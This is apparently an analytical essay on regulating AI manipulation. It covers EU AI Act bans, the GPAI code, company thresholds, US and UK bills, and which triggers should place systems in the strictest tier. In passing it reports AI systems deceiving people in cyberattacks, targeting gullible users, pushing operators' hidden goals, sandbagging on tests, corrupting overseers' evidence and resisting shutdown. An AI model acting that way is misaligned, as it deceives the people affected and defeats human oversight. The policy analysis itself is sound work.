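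The agent's propensity is the hardest entry to fill in without testing. Agents may deceive people when nobody has told them to, as in the cyberattacks described in ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026). One test wouldn't be enough, because the models that manipulate most in one task often don't in another. In Zaman and colleagues' email task, Claude almost never hid messages from the user, even with explicit permission to manipulate, but it was about average in the sales and debating tasks.

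### Whether the abilities can be separated in a general model

The seven abilities may not be separate in a general model. A language model learns from the same text how people think, what persuades them and how they lie to each other, and further training may improve all of this at once. The results of Zamani and colleagues give this objection some support. In the Gemma family, the largest model beat the smallest at both forecasting reactions and choosing replies. Across all 15 model versions in the study, the correlation between the average forecasting score and the choosing score works out at about 0.6. The true correlation may be higher, because chance errors in the scores tend to lower the measured one.

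People's heights and weights are also correlated, but doctors still measure both. A correlation of 0.6 means one score accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other. The MindGames results are stronger evidence of a gap, since o3 was much better at using information about the rational program than at obtaining it. Such gaps could close as models improve, leaving the tests little to distinguish among the most capable models.

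If that happens, the list will still be useful for comparing products. If the developers of the tutor and the companion app both switch to the same powerful model, both products might score 3 for every ability that depends on the model alone. But the tutor's developer would still reward the model for what pupils learn, while the companion's developer would reward it for keeping people talking. The comparison would then focus mainly on these differences, along with what information each product keeps and whom it can contact.

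Developers could also save money on testing. If the abilities always improved together, a high score on a cheap forecasting test would be a reason to assume that the model could also manipulate people, unless an experiment showed otherwise. Without such a link, that score wouldn't justify treating an election forecaster as a manipulator.

The list also helps in choosing safeguards, because most safeguards affect only some of the abilities. Deleting an assistant's memory every night would make it hard for the assistant to manipulate Dana over months, but wouldn't stop it from inventing a deadline this afternoon. Requiring it to disclose that it earns a commission would reveal its aim, but it could still frighten her into buying.

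## What should place an AI system in the most strictly regulated tier

A rule requiring developers to delete an assistant's memory every night still lets them sell the product. A rule in the most strictly regulated tier may stop them from releasing a system or even building it, so the criterion for placing a system there matters a great deal. That criterion could be how well the system predicts people, how much it changes them, whether it can manipulate them, or whether it does. Existing laws, company policies and bills contain versions of all four, often mixed together.

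### What the EU bans outright

The strictest part of the European Union's AI Act is Article 5, which lists forbidden practices. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the July 2026 amendments.

Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Using such a technique is illegal only if it distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It also requires significant harm, but not deception.

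The false deadline given to Dana is plainly deceptive, but whether it is illegal may depend on how much money she loses. Suppose she moves $20,000 into a fund that charges 2% a year instead of 0.5%. This costs her about $300 in the first year, which a court might not consider significant. After 20 years, she would be about $12,000 poorer if both funds grew by 5% a year before fees. The kind lie that hurries her into a cheaper fund would probably be legal, because it saves her money. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Article 5 requires outcome harm as well as process harm.

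Someone would also have to prove that the deadline changed her decision, and nobody can observe what a single customer would have done without it. Point (a) also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so evidence from a randomised trial might be enough.

The Act partly avoids the problem of intention. Point (a) applies if distorting behaviour is the "objective, or the effect", so a company can't defend itself merely by showing that it wanted something else. But the word "purposefully" is still hard to apply to a system that learned its methods. If an assistant trained on customers' ratings starts flattering gullible people, nobody chose that technique, and a court would have to decide whose purpose counts.

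Article 5 also bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile, or to infer emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. These bans depend on the purpose and setting, not on how accurate the system is. A crime forecast of this kind is illegal even if it is right 95% of the time, and the law doesn't limit how accurate an election forecaster can be.

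According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the 2026 amendment left points (a) and (b) unchanged but added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell one whose design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable result that users can easily reproduce, unless the system has adequate safeguards. A system is therefore not illegal merely because it can make this material, but authorities can act before there is a victim. No similar rule exists for manipulation, though lawmakers could adopt one.

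### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to any AI system, however simple. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

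Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

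The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means are "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". The chapter mentions hidden influence only as an especially worrying case. Because the means include persuasion of any kind, the definition depends heavily on the word "distortion". An honest campaign that changes millions of minds may or may not count as distortion, and the glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) doesn't define the term.

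The glossary defines deception as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition avoids disputes about whether a model has intentions, but it covers more than most people would call deception. A model that gave thousands of voters the same wrong polling date would apparently count as deceiving them, even if it had picked up the mistake from its training data.

The code is more careful to separate the sources of risk. It distinguishes capabilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" from a model's tendency to use them harmfully, and from circumstances such as how many users the model has and which tools it can use. A company that followed this list closely would measure all three.

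It is less clear that manipulation fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, because such a risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. In AISI's research, further training made small open models as persuasive as the leading ones. Llama-3-8B learned to target gullible users in experiments by Williams and colleagues. It has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so Llama-3-8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the Act's threshold.

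Computing power is therefore a poor guide to which systems manipulate people now, though it may better indicate which ones could find new ways to do so. Even for that purpose, the threshold is becoming less useful. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider other thresholds, including ones based on capability.

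### Company thresholds

Google DeepMind already bases its threshold for harmful manipulation on capability. The threshold concerns influence "in direct human-AI interactions" (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*), so it does not seem to cover propaganda that a person generates with a model and then posts.

King distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits people's weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices, from beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest. Each definition specifies both a method and a result, so neither covers an assistant that uses selected true facts to steer Dana towards a bad fund, or one that frightens her into a good fund.

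Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, which the company still calls exploratory. In later Google research, King reported that success at manipulating people in one subject did not predict success in another, so an average score could hide a dangerous ability in, say, finance. Google plans to study audio, video, images and agents next. Until it does, results from text conversations are weak evidence about an agent that can telephone people.

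OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included a threshold for persuasion alongside those for cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, but the company removed persuasion in April 2025. Under the revised policy, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It decided that persuasion did not meet these conditions. It said it would address the risks through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

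Experiments on public opinion give this decision some support. Eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly moved people's views on basic income, and most of the effect of a single open conversation about policy faded within months. Harm of that kind isn't instantaneous and can be undone. But a software maintainer who is persuaded to accept malicious code can cause damage within hours, and some of it may be permanent. OpenAI's conditions are therefore a good reason not to worry about mass persuasion, but a weaker reason not to worry about the manipulation of a few people in important positions. The company has signed the EU's code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for the European market anyway.

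### Bills that would ban systems for their abilities

US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules for them. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

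The bill has two definitions of superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a lower threshold, covering a system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Manipulation could matter under this definition, since a system might disempower people by talking them into giving up control.

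The bill would also ban any system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the six include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, and penalties would include up to 20 years in prison.

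In Reason magazine in November 2026, Del Schlangen objected that this would outlaw AI that already exists. One characteristic on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack in this way. Schlangen added that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

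Schlangen's examples are research and hacking, but the objection is even stronger for deception. Breaking into a well-defended computer takes considerable skill, but almost any chatbot can write a lie such as "the fund closes tonight". GPT-4o, which is far from today's best models, promoted conspiracy theories effectively when researchers let it lie. If the capacity to deceive humans means the ability to make somebody believe something false, the bill would ban nearly every language model in use, including many that are clearly not early superintelligences. Its sponsors could reply that petty lies do not lead to superintelligence, so a court should read the item more narrowly. They may be right, but a company whose staff face prison would want to know how a court will read the item before it builds anything.

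Removing the capability is also a poor remedy for deception. The summary by Sanders and Casar has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A developer might be able to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a certain weapon, but removing an assistant's capacity to deceive Dana would mean removing much of its ability to talk. Training can make the assistant lie less often, but that changes its propensity to deceive, not its capability.

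The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has narrower wording. According to the copy on congress.wiki, it defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators". This covers what a system does rather than what it could do, and it leaves out lies to customers, so an assistant that deceived Dana on the company's orders would not be scheming. The consequences are also milder. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that developers would have to give an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy detailed information about a system before deploying it.

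A British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI defines the dangerous capability by its target, human authorities. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes its definition of systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Dana's assistant clearly doesn't meet that definition, but a system that could deceive a whole government might. Testing for petty deception takes an afternoon, but nobody can test for this larger capability directly.

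### Ranking systems by other properties, or limiting what they learn

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes ranking AI systems by autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). The top tier is for systems that have all three to a high degree, which he considers the most dangerous. Its definition doesn't mention manipulation. Developers would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and control before building these systems. They would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the systems caused even if the developers had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from that liability, which would give companies a reason to build those instead. Aguirre also proposes hard limits on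 the computing power used to train and run any system.

This scheme spares regulators from having to agree on what manipulation is. It also accounts for autonomy, which persuasion tests don't measure. An agent that can choose whom to contact, invent a reason for writing and try again elsewhere is more dangerous than an equally persuasive chatbot that only replies to people who contact it. But a companion app with little autonomy could stay out of the top tier while making millions of lonely people dependent on it. Aguirre would presumably put such an app in a lower tier, with milder rules. Strict liability might not help its users much either, because they would still have to show that the app had caused the harm.

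In a November 2025 essay in *Noema*, Martin Skladany proposes acting earlier, by keeping data on human weaknesses out of training. This would regulate what a system understands about people. A system that had never learned how fear distorts judgement would presumably be less able to exploit it, whatever the system's goals and whoever was using it. The rule would also protect people from a system that hid its abilities during tests.

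Knowledge of human weakness is hard to separate from other knowledge of people. Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of examples of weakness. A doctor's assistant needs to know that frightened patients forget what they hear, and a tutor needs to know why pupils give up. Someone building a tool to warn people about false deadlines would need much the same data as someone inventing those deadlines.

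The evidence also suggests that a ban on certain training data would often fail to prevent manipulation. In the MindGames experiments, o3 persuaded people without learning much about their particular weaknesses. Llama-3-8B learned whom to target from the rewards it received in further training, and the customers in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues revealed their money troubles during the conversation. Such a ban is more plausible for narrow products. For example, a regulator could forbid a savings company to train its assistant on records of which customers had fallen for past scams.

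### Four triggers applied to four systems

Which of the four invented systems (the election forecaster, the maths tutor, the companion app and the general agent) belong in the top tier depends heavily on the criterion for entry. If the tier is for systems that could do severe harm by manipulating people, and its rules allow them to be halted, the agent belongs there because it has the relevant abilities, an email account and long-term goals. The forecaster and the tutor don't. The companion app is harder to place because it often manipulates people, but its developer could probably stop this by no longer rewarding it for keeping them talking.

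For each trigger based on an ability, the table below puts a system in the top tier if it scored 3 out of 3 for that ability.

| Trigger | Election forecaster | Tutor | Companion app | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive skill: forecasts very accurately what people will do | In | Out | In | Out |
| Persuasive effect: changes people much more than a control group | Out | In | In | In |
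| Manipulative capability: is very good at bypassing reasoning when directed to | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Manipulative conduct: manipulates often in ordinary use | Out | Out | In | Depends on its goals and instructions |

Predictive skill works worst as a trigger. It would include the forecaster, which never talks to anyone, and exclude the agent, which scored only 2 for predicting behaviour. Lowering the threshold to 2 would include the agent, but also the other three systems. The trigger would also cover designs such as Scientist AI, which are meant to be safe because they only predict. The argument for it is that a good predictor supplies most of what a manipulator needs, but a regulator can instead apply the strictest tier when someone connects the predictor to a goal and an audience.

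Persuasive effect is the easiest trigger to measure, and using it avoids arguments about where manipulation begins. It may be the right trigger for preventing a takeover, where the method of persuasion makes no difference. For other purposes, it would restrict systems for being convincing, even when they are truthful. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o would reach a 10-point threshold both when it truthfully argued against conspiracy theories and when it lied to promote them. The truthful version that promoted them would fall below the threshold, even though it selected facts misleadingly.

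A company could stay below such a threshold by making its model less informative, which would be a strange thing for a safety rule to encourage. The threshold could also miss slow influence, like the companion app's, if testers measured only one conversation.

Manipulative capability separates the agent from the tutor better than the first two triggers do. At the stricter setting it misses the companion app, and at a setting of 2 it catches both the app and the agent. In practice, though, a regulator would have to specify the goal and the people tested, and a capable system might do badly on purpose. The EU's code counts detecting a test and underperforming in it as a form of deception.

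The bigger problem is that regulators can learn little about a product from this trigger once powerful general models are everywhere. If the tutor's developer switched to the model the agent uses, the tutor could reach the top tier without having misled any pupil. A regulator would have to raise the threshold from "can deceive somebody" to something like "can get people to do seriously harmful things that honest persuasion couldn't". That is closer to what most people fear, but researchers can't ethically run the experiment needed to show that a system meets it.

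Using manipulative conduct as the criterion for the strictest tier would cover a manipulative companion app but not a well-behaved tutor, whatever model the tutor runs on. It would also give developers a reason to train their systems better. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed an operator's hidden goal, while the Gemini models usually did, which shows that good conduct is achievable. But conduct varies with the task and the instructions, so an agent can behave well in every test and badly in a situation that nobody tested. Further training can also undo good conduct, as it did with GPT-4o's refusals. And if the criterion were only how often a system manipulates, an ineffective sales bot that constantly invents deadlines would be in the same tier as the most dangerous systems, even though fines would be enough to deal with it.

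### Acting before anyone has come to harm

Mistakes of this kind are tolerable in a lower tier. If a regulator wrongly requires the tutor's developer to publish an extra report, the developer loses a few weeks of work. In the top tier, a wrong decision may destroy a useful product or let through a system that nobody can later control, and the regulator has to decide before seeing any harm.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. A narrow trigger might put 9 of the dangerous systems and 50 harmless ones in the strictest tier. A trigger as broad as "can deceive humans" would put all 1,000 there, including the 990 harmless ones.

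| Trigger | Dangerous systems banned | Harmless systems banned | Harmless bans per dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 9 | 50 | about 6 |
| Broad | 10 | 990 | 99 |
| Extra bans from choosing the broad one | 1 | 940 | 940 |

The narrow trigger is worth having if letting one dangerous system through is more than about 6 times as bad as banning a harmless one. Replacing it with the broad trigger is worthwhile only if letting one through is more than 940 times as bad.

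People who expect superintelligence to threaten human survival will think the threshold of 940 is easily met. This is the best argument for a broad trigger, and they can accept it without thinking that most of the banned systems are dangerous. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

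The ability to deceive is a further reason to regulate a system before it behaves badly, because deception can defeat the other safeguards. A regulator who waits for bad conduct relies on tests, logs and the system's own answers to detect it, and a system that can deceive its overseers may corrupt all three. That ability is therefore a reasonable warning sign even in a system that has never used it. However, this argument supports a rule about deceiving overseers and only weakly supports one about deceiving people in general.

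*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban on AI that leads to human extinction is useless because nobody could enforce it afterwards, so the law has to forbid risky precursors, as safety law and export controls already do. The essay also says the thresholds must be clear, and credits the success of nuclear treaties to their bans on concrete precursors. By that standard, the Sanders and Casar bill is right to name precursors, but the capacity to deceive humans is a poor one to choose because it is harder to measure than uranium enrichment. Whether a model can deceive people depends on whom it talks to, about what, and how hard the testers try.

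One argument for a narrow trigger is that a law broad enough to make every chatbot illegal would leave officials to choose which developers to prosecute, and their choices would become the real rule. The public would also lose AI tools that tutor students and assist doctors. Honest developers might stop work while less scrupulous ones moved abroad, although the bill's sponsors want international agreements to prevent that. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

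The choice is easier if the top tier has more than one consequence. Temporarily halting a harmless system for testing does much less damage than permanently banning it. If the halt does a hundredth of the harm, the figure of 940 falls to 9.4, and a fairly broad trigger becomes reasonable even for people who doubt the most extreme risks. A permanent ban would need stronger evidence. The Sanders and Casar bill has both a pause and a ban. The pause applies at 10^25 operations, the same computing threshold as the EU's presumption, but the bill puts precursor characteristics under the ban, where a broad definition does the most damage.

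A regulator could instead decide which systems to halt for testing based on their manipulative capability, and then decide which may go on sale based on their conduct, safeguards and access to people. This would resemble the EU's new rule on sexual images, under which a system that can produce them is legal if it has adequate safeguards. The agent's developer would have to show, for instance, that the agent can't write to strangers without approval and doesn't mislead its overseers. A tutor running on the same model could pass quickly, since it talks only to its pupils and only about maths. The companion app's conduct would be banned even if its abilities were modest.

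The weak point of such a rule is the word "adequate". In the EU's version, adequacy depends partly on whether someone could get the forbidden result without significant technical modification. If further training of the kind that removed GPT-4o's refusals counts as significant, a company could publicly release a highly manipulative model whose only safeguard is that it was trained to refuse. If it doesn't, the company would have to control who can retrain the model, and could not safely publish its weights, the numbers needed to run and alter it.
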